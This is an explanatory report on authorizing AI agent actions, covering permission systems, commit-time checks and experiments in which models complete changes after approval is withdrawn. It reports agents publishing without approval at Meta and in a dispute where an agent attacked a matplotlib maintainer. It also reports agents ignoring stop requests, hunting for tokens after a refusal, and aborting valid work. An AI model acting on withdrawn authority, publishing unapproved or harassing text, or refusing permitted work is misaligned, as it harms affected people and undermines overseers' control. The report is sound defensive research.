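Stating the scope in the prompt is still useful when a service enforces it. An agent that can see what it may do wastes fewer calls on requests the service will refuse, and it can ask for missing access early.

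### Authorizing one exact operation

A scope that permits transfers does not specify the amount or the recipient. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a project by two universities and Microsoft, proposes PAuth, a system that authorizes each operation with its details. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is above $1,000.

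1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot alter it, and both banks receive it.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the task into simple code. Ordinary software then derives the exact call that the bank should expect. For Chase, that is a transfer to the Citi account of the balance divided by four, provided the balance exceeds $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature, so the agent cannot change the figure.
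4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches Citi's signed figure. Chase repeats the calculation and accepts the transfer.
5. If the agent requests $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that specific transfer.

No fixed scope could express this, because nobody knows the amount until Citi returns the balance. Authorization also covers only what the task implies, so there is no general permission to make transfers left to revoke. However, PAuth relies on each service to stop an agent from replaying an authorized call in another session.

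Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634, but "blocked" means that the service asks the user, who may still approve the call. This is weaker than Hagverdiyev's refusals because it relies on the user to notice the deviation, and Anthropic's paid testers caught few planted commands.

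PAuth authorized 71 of the 100 tasks as originally worded without asking the user anything. The other 29 were vague or referred to other documents, such as a request to add a colleague to "the necessary channels". After the researchers rewrote them with every detail, PAuth authorized all 100. The agent could propose the detailed version for the user to confirm, so that one approval replaces a series of small ones. The user would need to read that version carefully, because the services will enforce whatever it contains.

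PAuth requires more of services than OpenFGA does. Every service needs a language model to interpret the task. Each also sees the task's full text, so the user's bank would learn about the other errands in the same request. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038, which is small for a payment but would add up over millions of routine reads.

### What each test measures

The five studies examine different parts of the same process, so their percentages cannot be ranked against each other.

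| Study | Who sets the scope | What applies it | What the study measured | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan | A classifier that reads the request | The service that issues credentials | Access removed, and necessary access withheld | No attacks |
| Hagverdiyev | The researcher | The tool's service | Whether harmful requests ran | Misuse within the scope |
| Siu and colleagues | The benchmark's rules | The model, from its prompt | Whether the model acted when allowed and refused when not | No tools actually ran |
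| Sharma and colleagues | Each service, from the signed task | The service, which asks the user about mismatches | Whether each call matched the task | How users answer |
| Wang and colleagues | The user's instructions and a developer's rules | Software between the agent and its tools | Unsafe actions as instructions and facts change | Simulated users |

A company could combine several of these methods. A classifier could propose a task's permissions, OpenFGA could record them with an expiry time and a call limit, and the tool's server could check them at each call. For payments, the server could also check the exact amount and recipient. If the classifier proposed the wrong permissions, OpenFGA would still record them and the server would still enforce them.

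None of the five studies closed a task and then tested whether the task's access still worked. Zhu and Wang's experiments come closest, but they cover only a few runs in an artificial setting. A company can check its own system by closing a test task and then repeating one of that task's calls, both under the old task and under a new one. The company should also leave a message in a queue before closing the task and see whether the message goes out.

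## What agents do when an approval is withdrawn

A company that approves a release may withdraw its approval before the agent acts. Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* gives the example of an agent with permission to deploy a program. While the agent works, the owner revokes the only approval. The program hasn't changed, so a check that compares it with the reviewed version still passes, and the agent deploys it without approval.

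An agent could publish the lamp page the same way. Suppose the manager approves it at 10:00 and withdraws approval at 10:05 because a photographer has disputed the rights to a picture. At 10:06 the page still matches the fingerprint of the approved version, which shows that the content is unchanged but not that the manager still wants to publish it.

Santos-Grueiro calls the missing requirement commit-time authorization, where a commit is the moment an action takes lasting effect. The paper tests what language models do when their authority changes halfway through a task, and which checks stop an action that is no longer authorized.

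### The rule

At the moment of effect, one complete justification must meet five conditions:

- Its grant is live: nobody has revoked it, and it has not expired.
- Its facts are current, such as the version of a ticket that the approver read.
- Its prerequisites are finished, such as another agent's part of the job.
- Its binding is exact: it names this action, on this target, with this content.
- Its path is permitted: nobody has cancelled the run or the branch of work that produced the action.

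In simplified notation, where e is the action, t is the moment of effect and J is a justification:

Authorized(e, t) ⇔ ∃J: Live(J, t) ∧ Current(J, t) ∧ Finished(J, t) ∧ Match(J, e) ∧ Path(J, t)

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and ∧ means "and". In the deployment example, Match and Current are true but Live is false, so the action is unauthorized even if someone reviewed the program carefully.

Some policies need fewer than all five conditions. For example, Santos-Grueiro's policy for publishing code with git requires a live grant, current facts and an exact binding. If the agent cannot supply evidence that a policy requires, the service withholds the action.

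### Why valid parts of two approvals do not combine

All five conditions have to hold for the same approval. J. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a ticket that has moved from version 7 to version 8. Approval 3 covers a change to version 7, and approval 4 covers a change to version 8. The approver has withdrawn only approval 4.

| Justification | Is the grant live? | Does it cover the current version? | Is the change authorized? |
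|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes | No |
| The grant from approval 3 with the version record from approval 4 | Yes | Yes | No, because nobody approved this combination |

Suppose the agent pays whatever refund the ticket requests, and the amount rose from $40 in version 7 to $400 in version 8. The approver accepted $40 in approval 3, then accepted $400 in approval 4 but later withdrew approval 4. A program that checks each condition separately finds a live approval (approval 3) and a current version record (approval 4), so it pays $400. In notation, it tests (∃J: Live(J, t)) ∧ (∃K: Current(K, t)), which allows J and K to be different approvals.

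Requiring a single justification J helps only if nobody can assemble one by combining evidence from different justifications. CommitGate, the software Santos-Grueiro built to apply the rule, therefore checks that every piece of evidence carries the identity of the same justification. When Santos-Grueiro removed that check, CommitGate accepted the combined evidence and the change went through.

The rule does not block an action just because one approval is no longer valid. If approval 4 were still valid, it would authorize the $400 payment regardless of approval 3. Santos-Grueiro constructed the mixed case for the test and found no instance of it among the advisories. Separate checks are therefore known to have this weakness, but it is not known to have caused losses.

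### Agents whose authority changes during a task

The service study gave five models 18 invented tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a service that Santos-Grueiro controlled. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (a small model that ran locally), Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held.

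After the agent's first preparation step or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. In one condition the agent received no signal, in another a factual notice came with the result of the preparation step, and in the third the agent received no notice but had a tool for checking the approval's status. Each task ran with two different changes by the owner, giving 36 runs per model and condition. No service checked the agent's authority in these runs, so only the model could stop the agent's change.

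| Model | Unauthorized completions, no signal | With a notice | With a status tool | Runs in which the model used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Sonnet | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

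Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests.

The first column is weaker evidence about the models than it appears, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent's ordinary tools could not have revealed the withdrawal. Any agent that finished the job in those runs would have done so without authority. In the other 14, the agent could have found out by rereading the record, but the models often relied on what they had read earlier. GPT made the unauthorized change in 8 of those 14 runs, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

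A notice greatly reduced unauthorized completions. To check that the notice was the cause, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs in which the model had behaved identically up to the change. In these pairs, unauthorized completions fell from 17 to 0 for GPT, from 29 to 0 for Sonnet and from 32 to 8 for Gemma. Timing partly explains Qwen's result. In 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions in runs with a notice, Qwen sent the change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive.

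The status tool helped only GPT, which used it in 34 of 36 runs and nearly stopped making unauthorized changes. Sonnet obeyed every notice but used the tool in only 12 runs. A company that withdraws an approval should therefore notify the agent rather than rely on it to check.

Older models were less responsive even to direct requests. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents would halt in the middle of a routine server check when asked. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs. When the request appeared in the conversation, they always finished the check first and then mentioned the request in their final report. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs. In a separate test with six models, a program that ended the agent's loop as soon as the halt signal appeared stopped the agent in all 120 runs, compared with 28 of 120 when the decision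 was left to the model.

The two experiments differ in their instructions as well as in the age of their models. Santos-Grueiro's instructions made the change conditional on a valid approval, whereas Munirathinam's agents had only a task and then an unexpected request to abandon it. Clear instructions may account for some of the improvement.

### Stopping without giving up on permitted work

An agent can avoid every unauthorized change by refusing all work, so Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would complete valid tasks. The models received 54 invented tasks with a record of whether the authority was still valid, and could only commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 actions that the record flagged as invalid. The other models committed few or none, but they also aborted many valid tasks. GPT aborted all 54 on the grounds that another check was needed, which the test did not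 allow. Sonnet committed 22 of the 54, and Gemma 25.

With real tools the models did much better. GPT and Sonnet completed all 72 service tasks in which nothing changed. The notices also led GPT to finish the task with valid authority in 11 of its 36 runs with a notice, for instance by first updating an outdated record, and Sonnet to do so in 8. In most of the other runs with a notice, they stopped without finishing the task, which was usually right because most of the changes left no permitted way to finish.

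The study also ran every task on a protected service that checked authority itself. That service applied no unauthorized changes, as its design guarantees, so these runs mainly show how the agents responded to a refusal. Each model had 42 runs in which a permitted way forward existed. GPT found it in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. A refusal that names the missing condition would presumably help the weaker models, but the study did not compare refusal messages.

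Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested newer models on both duties. They gave GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 a total of 300 rejections and 300 approvals for changes to retail orders. The models carried out none of the rejected actions and left 7 of the approved ones unfinished. In some of those 7 cases, the model asked again about something the customer had already approved.

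### Task scores that ignore authority

Most tests of agents compare the final state of a database with the state the user wanted. Santos-Grueiro used three tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) from one such test, τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated shop's customers. Santos-Grueiro kept the official scoring but added a permission to act on the customer's account, which the owner could revoke, and a tool for checking the permission.

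| Condition | Runs | Successes by the official score | Runs with an unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission stays valid, no check | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Permission stays valid, service checks it | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Owner revokes just before the change, no check | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Owner revokes just before the change, service checks it | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent learns of the revocation from the status tool, no check | 12 | 0 | 0 |

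The scorer gave full credit to all 13 unauthorized changes because the database matched the expected state. It gave no credit to the runs in which the service correctly refused. A developer choosing between the two systems by this score would pick the one that ignores revocation.

The owner revoked the permission after the models' last chance to check it, so they are not to blame for the 13 changes. When the status tool did report the revocation, all four models that used it withheld the change. The last row excludes Qwen, which never used the tool. Three tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens, but one would be enough to show that the score does not measure authority.

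### Tested code without permission to publish

In the coding study, Santos-Grueiro used OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents, to have agents fix two old bugs in Requests, a widely used programming library. The fixes were demonstrably good. Each agent edited the code, ran the tests, saved the result and asked a release service to publish it. The service kept the repository where the agents could not access it, and held separate grants for publishing to production and to staging.

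The instructions named a command for checking the approval's status and told the agent to publish to staging if it lost approval for production. Each model did both tasks twice under each of four conditions. The table combines the results for GPT, Fable and Sonnet.

| Condition | Published to production | Published only to staging | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval stays valid, service checks it | 12 of 12, all authorized | 0 | 0 |
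| Owner revokes silently, service checks the grant | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Owner revokes visibly, service checks the grant | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Owner revokes silently, service checks only the repository | 12 of 12, all unauthorized | 0 | 0 |

All the code these three models published passed its tests, including the 12 unauthorized releases. Passing the tests was enough to justify a work approval but not a release approval, which depends on a decision outside the code. A company that publishes automatically whenever the tests pass is treating work approval as release approval.

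The service that checked only the repository verified that nobody else had changed the target, so it would have caught a conflict between two programmers. It still allowed every release whose approval had been revoked.

None of the three models checked the status before first trying to publish, although the instructions told them how. After the refusal, they used staging in 11 of the 12 silent cases, and GPT stopped in the other. Using staging was a good outcome because staging had its own approval and the company got a tested copy to examine. But this outcome depended on the instructions. An agent that is refused and has no permitted alternative may look for another way to get access, as the agent at PocketOS did.

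Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs. Most of the other runs ended in errors or reached the step limit, even when the approval was valid, so their failure to publish is not evidence of restraint.

### Software that acts on an old answer

Even a careful model cannot stop an action if the software around it carries out the action without calling it again. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it. Version 1.4.4 displays the state at the time of the model's request, accepts an answer later, and then runs the call without checking whether anything has changed. Santos-Grueiro changed the owner's records during that pause. All 28 waiting writes went through without authority, and the models had no turn in which to object. With CommitGate and a ticket service that checked each write, none of the 28 went through without authority.

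An approval can become outdated without anyone revoking it. All five models sometimes requested two changes to the same ticket at once, and a person approved both against version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval no longer matched the ticket, but LangChain applied the second change anyway.

Deng and colleagues found a similar fault in Agno, another toolkit. A user approved a bank transfer, then sent a message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. Agno executed the first transfer before it processed the message. This happened in all four test cases with each of the three models. In another test, the user approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. A separate payment used up the reserve, and Agno still made the transfer.

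Some workflows perform an action even when the reviewer rejects it. Deng and colleagues replayed 59 public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and pressed "Reject" in each. Four performed the action anyway. Three never read the answer, and the fourth followed its rejection branch but recorded the status as "Approved". The approval step in all four looks sound in a diagram, but pressing "Reject" in a test copy quickly shows whether a rejection stops the action.

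### Checking in the same step as the effect

The obvious remedy is to check the approval again just before acting. This leaves a gap, however short, in which the owner can revoke the approval after the check and before the change. To close it, the service that makes the change has to check and act as one indivisible step:

1. The service locks the records for the approval and the target, so nobody can alter either.
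2. It looks for one complete justification that meets all the conditions.
3. If it finds one, it makes the change. Otherwise it refuses.
4. It releases the lock.

The service now refuses the step if a revocation takes effect first. Otherwise, the step was authorized when it happened.

Santos-Grueiro compared the indivisible check with weaker ones in three small systems that controlled a web page, a ticket and a branch of code. Every arrangement received 12 valid and 12 invalid requests and let the valid ones through. With no check, all 12 invalid requests took effect. A last-minute check of the target stopped 3, and the indivisible check stopped all 12, with or without CommitGate in front of it.

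A company whose approvals and data sit in one service may therefore not need a product like CommitGate. CommitGate is still convenient there, because it can refuse early, report which piece of evidence is missing and choose among several approvals. It becomes necessary for safety when the service cannot check the whole justification itself.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, generated 4,403 cases in which something had changed between the decision and the action. A check at the time of the decision let all of them through. When the action took effect, checking only that it was the same action let through 2,665, and checking only the authority and related records let through 1,719. Checking both stopped every invalid case and accepted all 5,899 valid ones.

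*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to human approvals. Its design records each decision together with the evidence the person reviewed. A separate program, the only one with the credential for the outside action, compares that record with the artifact, the policy version and the steps the workflow took. The evidence for the design comes from reconstructing 271,035 past traces and checking invented plans, so it does not show how the design performs with live agents.

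An agent can use such a check only if its tools provide it. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that merges a pull request through GitHub's MCP server. The company has reviewed one commit, or saved version of the code, but the programmer can add another before the merge. The tested merge tool had no field for the reviewed commit, and in a controlled run it merged the newer one. Reading the pull request again cannot fix this, because a new commit can arrive after the last reading. GitHub's programming interface accepts the expected commit as a condition of the merge. With that condition, all 25 test merges of the reviewed commit succeeded, and none of the 25 with a newer commit went through.

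Strict binding can also cause unnecessary refusals. In the LangChain tests, Santos-Grueiro tied each approval to the whole version of a ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read caused three or four refusals per model. In a separate test, approvals tied only to the relevant facts let through all nine harmless cases that a service-wide change counter had blocked. For the lamp page, the release approval should depend on the price and the photographs, but not on comments added to the project folder.

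### A single-use reservation between two services

One lock cannot cover two services owned by different departments or companies. If the approval is in one system and the ticket in another, the ticket service can ask about the approval, but the answer may be out of date by the time it makes the change. In the paper on commit-time authorization, Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, a short-lived grant for one exact action:

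1. The approval service confirms that the original approval is live and complete.
2. It issues a reservation that names the action, the content, the ticket version, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
3. The ticket service checks in one step that the reservation matches the request, has not expired and has an unused number. It also checks that the ticket is still at the named version.
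4. In that same step, it makes the change and records the number as used. A second attempt with the same reservation fails.

Santos-Grueiro tested five designs with 300 requests, 15 for each design in each of four cases. Every design allowed the requests in the two valid cases, but the designs differed when the approver withdrew the approval.

| Design | Approver withdraws before the last check | Approver withdraws after the last check |
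|---|---|---|
| No check | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Ticket service checks only the ticket version | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Agent's program asks both services again | Refused | Change goes through |
| A staged check asks both services again | Refused | Change goes through |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

In the last cell, the approver withdrew the approval after CommitGate's check but before the approval service issued the reservation, so the approval service refused to issue it. Revoking an approval does not cancel a reservation that has already been issued. In one test, a reservation issued at time 10 was due to expire at time 12. The owner revoked the approval at time 11, but the ticket service still accepted the reservation at time 12 and refused it at time 13.

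The longest possible gap is the reservation's lifetime plus twice the largest clock error. If a reservation lasts one second and each service's clock is accurate to two milliseconds, the gap is at most 1.004 seconds, compared with up to an hour for a one-hour access token. A one-second gap is acceptable for most releases. For the rest, the company needs reservations it can cancel or a procedure that makes both services commit together.

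A reservation must still last long enough for the request to complete. With 16 workers changing different tickets across two machines, 96.75% of requests completed with 100-millisecond reservations, and all completed with one-second reservations. When all the workers shared one client process, almost no requests finished within 100 milliseconds, because the process held reservations for a median of 342 milliseconds. When 16 workers tried to change the same ticket, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again from the new version, which a longer reservation would not prevent.

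The whole exchange took between 47 and 57 milliseconds, depending on where the services ran. CommitGate added less than one millisecond on average compared with a simpler program that checked the same evidence and used the same reservations, so that figure excludes the time the reservation itself takes. In one desktop run, issuing the reservation alone took about 26 to 30 milliseconds. That delay is too short to matter for a page release or a deployment, which a person may have taken an hour to approve, but it could matter for a service that makes thousands of small changes a second.

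Reservations can also protect a shared limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a task with permission for one purchase, in which the agent delegates to two others, each permitted to buy one item. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. If the system reserves part of the permitted quantity before each purchase, the second agent has nothing left to reserve. If a request times out and it is unclear whether the purchase succeeded, the system can keep the quantity reserved until the outcome is known.

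### Requests already on their way

A request that a system has already authorized can take effect after a revocation, like the queued message that Zhu and Wang describe. Santos-Grueiro tested this in Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, and Kafka, which passes messages between programs. Each test paused an authorized request, revoked the permission and then let the request continue. The request took effect in all 30 Kubernetes runs and all 10 Kafka runs. In the Kafka runs, every server had already applied the revocation.

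Because the tests paused the requests on purpose, the counts show that this can happen, but not how often. Both systems followed their documented rules. They stopped new requests, but the rules did not guarantee that they would stop requests already authorized.

For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro built a gate that blocks new use of the revoked permission and reports success only after older requests have finished. In 10 repeated tests, no writes occurred after the gate reported success. Someone who revokes an approval waits slightly longer but can rely on the report. The gate covers one kind of write on a fixed set of servers, so a company that uses Kafka differently would have to test its own setup.

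### What the experiments assume

The tasks in the service study are invented, and each ran once per condition. The rates describe how models react when someone deliberately makes a change at the worst moment. They do not estimate how often approvals lapse in ordinary work. Santos-Grueiro also wrote the authorization policies, including those added to the retail and coding tasks. In the service study, the protected service and the program that labelled the results applied the same rule, so a mistake in that rule would affect both.

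Anthropic's interface declined 107 of Fable's 288 service runs. Claude Platform Docs' *Refusals and fallback* explains that Fable and several other Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request. Santos-Grueiro reports that the refusals fell in a cyber security category, which also catches harmless security work. They were about as common when nothing changed (26 of 72 runs) as when something did (81 of 216), so they were probably not a response to the revocation. But they removed some tasks entirely, so Fable's results cover a different set of tasks, which may be easier or harder than the set the other models faced. Sonnet had no refusals.

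The guarantee against unauthorized changes also depends on who supplies the evidence. Santos-Grueiro gave a computer-checked proof that a service following the rule never makes a change without a valid justification. The proof assumes that the approval service is honest, that no request can bypass the check, and that the policy lists every fact that matters. When Santos-Grueiro made CommitGate's lookup falsely report old evidence as current, CommitGate's early check passed in all three test systems.

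An outside test illustrates the last assumption. Shu rebuilt CommitGuard, an earlier version of CommitGate, and ran it against 2,560 attacks from a broader test suite. The rebuilt version let through 44.5% of the invalid actions, compared with 25% for Shu's own design and none for CONTINUITY, the system the suite was written for. Santos-Grueiro replies that Shu's version used a different policy and final check, and that the suite also tests where data came from and how it was altered. Both accounts can be right, because a service enforces only the conditions in its policy. Before relying on such a check, a company has to list the facts that would make it withdraw a release approval and make sure the service can look up each one.

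## Agents that published without approval at Meta and in the matplotlib dispute

In Santos-Grueiro's experiments, an owner approved an action and then withdrew the approval. In two incidents in early 2026, agents published text that apparently nobody had approved. One agent answered a question on an internal Meta forum, and an employee who followed the answer exposed sensitive data to colleagues. The other published an article attacking a matplotlib volunteer who had rejected its code.

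### The forum answer at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval, according to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, which draws on reporting by The Information and The Verge. Another employee acted on the answer, which contained errors. For almost two hours, engineers had access to company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta classified the incident as SEV1, the second-highest level on its severity scale.

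Meta's spokesperson blamed the employee who followed the agent's advice, telling The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that the employee could have avoided the problem by knowing better or making other checks. A footer identified the answer as automated, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. Meta also said that nobody had mishandled user data. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

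Meta is right that a person, not the agent, made the technical change, but the agent also acted when it posted the answer. If it had returned its analysis only to the engineer who requested it, the other employee would not have seen it unless the engineer shared it. Readers could tell from the footer that a bot had written the answer, but not whether the engineer had checked it.

A release approval might not have prevented the exposure, because the engineer might not have noticed the errors. Neither Landymore nor The Decoder describes the errors in enough detail to judge how obvious they were. Requiring a review of the access change itself would have guarded against bad advice from any source, including a human colleague.

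### The article about a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is an open-source Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, offered the project a small change to make the library faster. In *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), Rathbun reported that the first version had replaced a function in all 52 places it occurred, and that the project's automated build had failed. The agent then limited the change to three places and measured a 36% speedup.

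Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. Shambaugh had written up the task to give new programmers practice. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* adds that the maintainers later decided the speedup was too fragile to be worth including, so they would not have merged the code whoever had written it.

The agent recorded its next steps in a log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, wrote an article accusing him of hypocrisy, published it on its website, and posted a link on the closed pull request. In the log, the agent described the result as "a permanent public record". In passages of the article preserved by the AI Incident Database, it attributed the rejection to insecurity and accused Shambaugh of protecting "his little fiefdom".

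### What the operator had authorized

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published parts of the operator's statement. The operator had set the agent up to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, open pull requests and respond to issues. It was also supposed to run a website, "blog frequently" about its work and document its engagement on GitHub. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

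The operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing the article before it appeared. The agent had permanent access to publish on subjects it chose itself, without anyone's approval, and the operator had told it in advance not to ask about replies. When the agent reported negative reactions, the operator said only "you should act more professional" and left it running for six days after the article came out.

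This account comes from an anonymous person with reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent at all. The agent's GitHub data supports the first explanation. Shambaugh found that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. But the operator could still have sent it a short private message. If the operator ordered the article, a person approved its release, and the fault lay with that decision.

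### What deletion could undo

In both cases, somebody could have reviewed the text between preparation and release.

| | Meta forum | Matplotlib dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Analyzing the question and writing an answer | Researching Shambaugh and writing the article |
| Release | Posting the answer in the forum | Pushing the article to a public website, then linking to it from the pull request |
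| Audience | Employees with access to the forum | Anyone online, including the other maintainers |
| Who could have approved it | The engineer who requested the analysis | The operator |
| What deletion could do | Stop more employees from following the advice | Stop new readers from finding the original page |
| What deletion could not do | Reverse the access change, or make engineers forget data they had seen | Remove copies, or change the minds of people who had read it |

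At Meta, closing the access mattered more than deleting the post. Even if the post had disappeared a minute after the employee read it, someone would still have had to find and reverse the change the employee made.

The matplotlib article spread further. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reported that someone had taken the article down, although it was unclear who. The saved version in the site's public code history was still accessible, as was the agent's comment linking to the article. Shambaugh's later account implies that the article was still online after the agent apologized, so it may have been taken down only briefly or at only one address.

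The apology appeared within about a day but could not reach everyone who had read the article. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. Ars Technica then covered the dispute in a story containing quotes that Shambaugh had never written. It withdrew the story and admitted that AI had generated the quotes. Deleting the agent's article would not have corrected the errors in that story.

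### How a draft-only permission works

A draft-only permission lets an agent write text but not put it before its audience. At Meta, it could have worked like this:

1. The agent can read the question and save a draft in the engineer's private workspace. It has no credential that the forum accepts for posting.
2. The engineer reads the draft beside the question, then edits it, discards it or presses "Post".
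3. A separate program posts that exact text to that thread, under the engineer's name and with a note that an agent drafted it.
4. If the agent changes the draft after the engineer presses "Post", the program refuses to post it.

This would have been little extra work for the engineer, who had asked for the analysis and presumably meant to read it. Posting the answer under the engineer's name would also have made it clear to colleagues that the engineer had accepted responsibility for it.

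MJ Rathbun's website needed a different arrangement, because pushing a file to its repository also published it. The agent could have saved its posts in a private repository, and the operator could have copied selected ones to the public site. A separate branch of the public repository would not have been enough, because anyone could have read that too.

The operator said they wanted the blog so they could read what the agent was doing instead of receiving messages from it. A private blog would have served that purpose equally well.

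The agent's comments on GitHub are harder to restrict. It used the same command-line program to research Shambaugh, open the pull request and post the link. Blocking all comments would have stopped it from posting the link there, but would also have blocked ordinary replies to reviewers. The operator could have held comments for approval, but that works only if the approver is willing to read them, and someone who tells an agent not to ask might approve every draft unread.

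It also has to cover every way the agent could publish. An agent without a posting tool can still post if it controls a browser that is logged in to the forum, or if it finds a usable token, as the PocketOS agent did.

### Why "help with this" does not settle whether to post

Neither Landymore nor The Decoder quotes the engineer's request to the Meta agent, so their accounts don't show how the agent came to post. Many everyday requests leave unclear whether an agent may post.

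| Request | What the person wants | Permission to post? |
|---|---|---|
| "Explain this question to me" | An explanation | No |
| "Help with this" | An explanation, a draft or a posted reply | No, because posting is only one possible meaning |
| "Write a reply to this" | A draft, most naturally | No |
| "Reply to this in the thread" | A posted reply | Yes, in that thread, although the person has not seen the text |

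When a request is unclear, the agent should prepare a draft. An engineer who wanted the reply posted loses only a few seconds pressing "Post", whereas if the engineer wanted an explanation and the agent posts its answer, colleagues may act on it before the engineer has read it.

The last request in the table authorizes a release without review of its content. That may be acceptable for an answer about the lunch menu, but it is a poor choice for advice about who can see user data.

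In the matplotlib case, the operator's instructions clearly allowed the agent to publish but did not limit the subject. An instruction to document engagement on GitHub could cover a summary of a reviewer's comments, but an agent could also read it as allowing an article about that reviewer's motives. The operator could have limited the blog to code changes and test results. An agent might still have ignored that limit, but the article would clearly have been outside its permission.

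### Developers' written rules for models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on how their models should handle such situations. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that an agent should fill in details missing from its instructions while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. Under that approach, Meta's agent could have chosen the wording and structure of its answer itself, but should have been much more cautious about posting it.

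The Model Spec also ranks instructions by source, so that OpenAI's rules take priority over a developer's and a developer's over a user's. Text that reaches the model through a tool has no authority by default. A claim in another agent's output that a manager has approved a post does not by itself give the model permission to publish.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that if an agent without the authority to approve an action relays an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved the action, not as the approval itself. Claude should also check consequential approvals against other information, especially for harmful or irreversible actions, and stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorized it to do. The constitution adds that pausing for a human is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive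 action.

Suppose a drafting agent tells the agent publishing the lamp page that the manager has approved the text. The publishing agent should look for the manager's approval in the company's records and confirm that it covers this version and this web address. If it finds no such approval, it should ask the manager. The drafting agent may be mistaken, for example because the manager approved an earlier draft.

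Neither incident is a good test of these rules. The accounts of the Meta incident do not name the model, and MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so it is unclear which one wrote the article. Rules about scope might not have prevented the article, since the operator had authorized the agent to blog. A rule against harming other people would have been more relevant.

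The agent's personality file, which the operator shared with Shambaugh, contained "Don't be an asshole" under the heading "The Only Real Rule". The same file told the agent to have strong opinions, call things out and not stand down. How a model balances such instructions may depend on the situation and on which model the operator is using. OpenClaw agents can also edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down was added.

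An agent cannot publish with a tool that cannot post, however the model interprets its instructions. In SudoBench, models sometimes broke limits stated in their prompts. Landymore recounts that an OpenClaw agent nearly wiped out the email inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, while ignoring her instructions to stop. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its own agents had taken routine instructions as wider permission than anyone intended.

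The posting tool cannot judge content, so an agent allowed to comment on pull requests can post an insult as easily as a bug report. Written rules can cover that case and others that nobody foresaw when setting up the tool. It makes sense to withhold the tool where a mistake would be serious, and to rely on instructions for the quality of what the agent may post.

### When standing permission to publish is reasonable

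With many agents, having a person approve every post would waste time. Suppose an agent posts 200 software test results a day to a team's channel. Approving them at 30 seconds each would take a person 100 minutes a day, and that person would probably stop reading them carefully within a week. Approval would also delay the results, which are useful because they arrive quickly. If one is wrong, the agent can post a correction to the same people.

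Much of what MJ Rathbun published was equally harmless, such as the report on the failed build that appeared on its blog the day before the attack on Shambaugh. An operator could reasonably let an agent publish such posts without review. But the same permission also covered the attack, and the operator had set up no way to tell the two apart.

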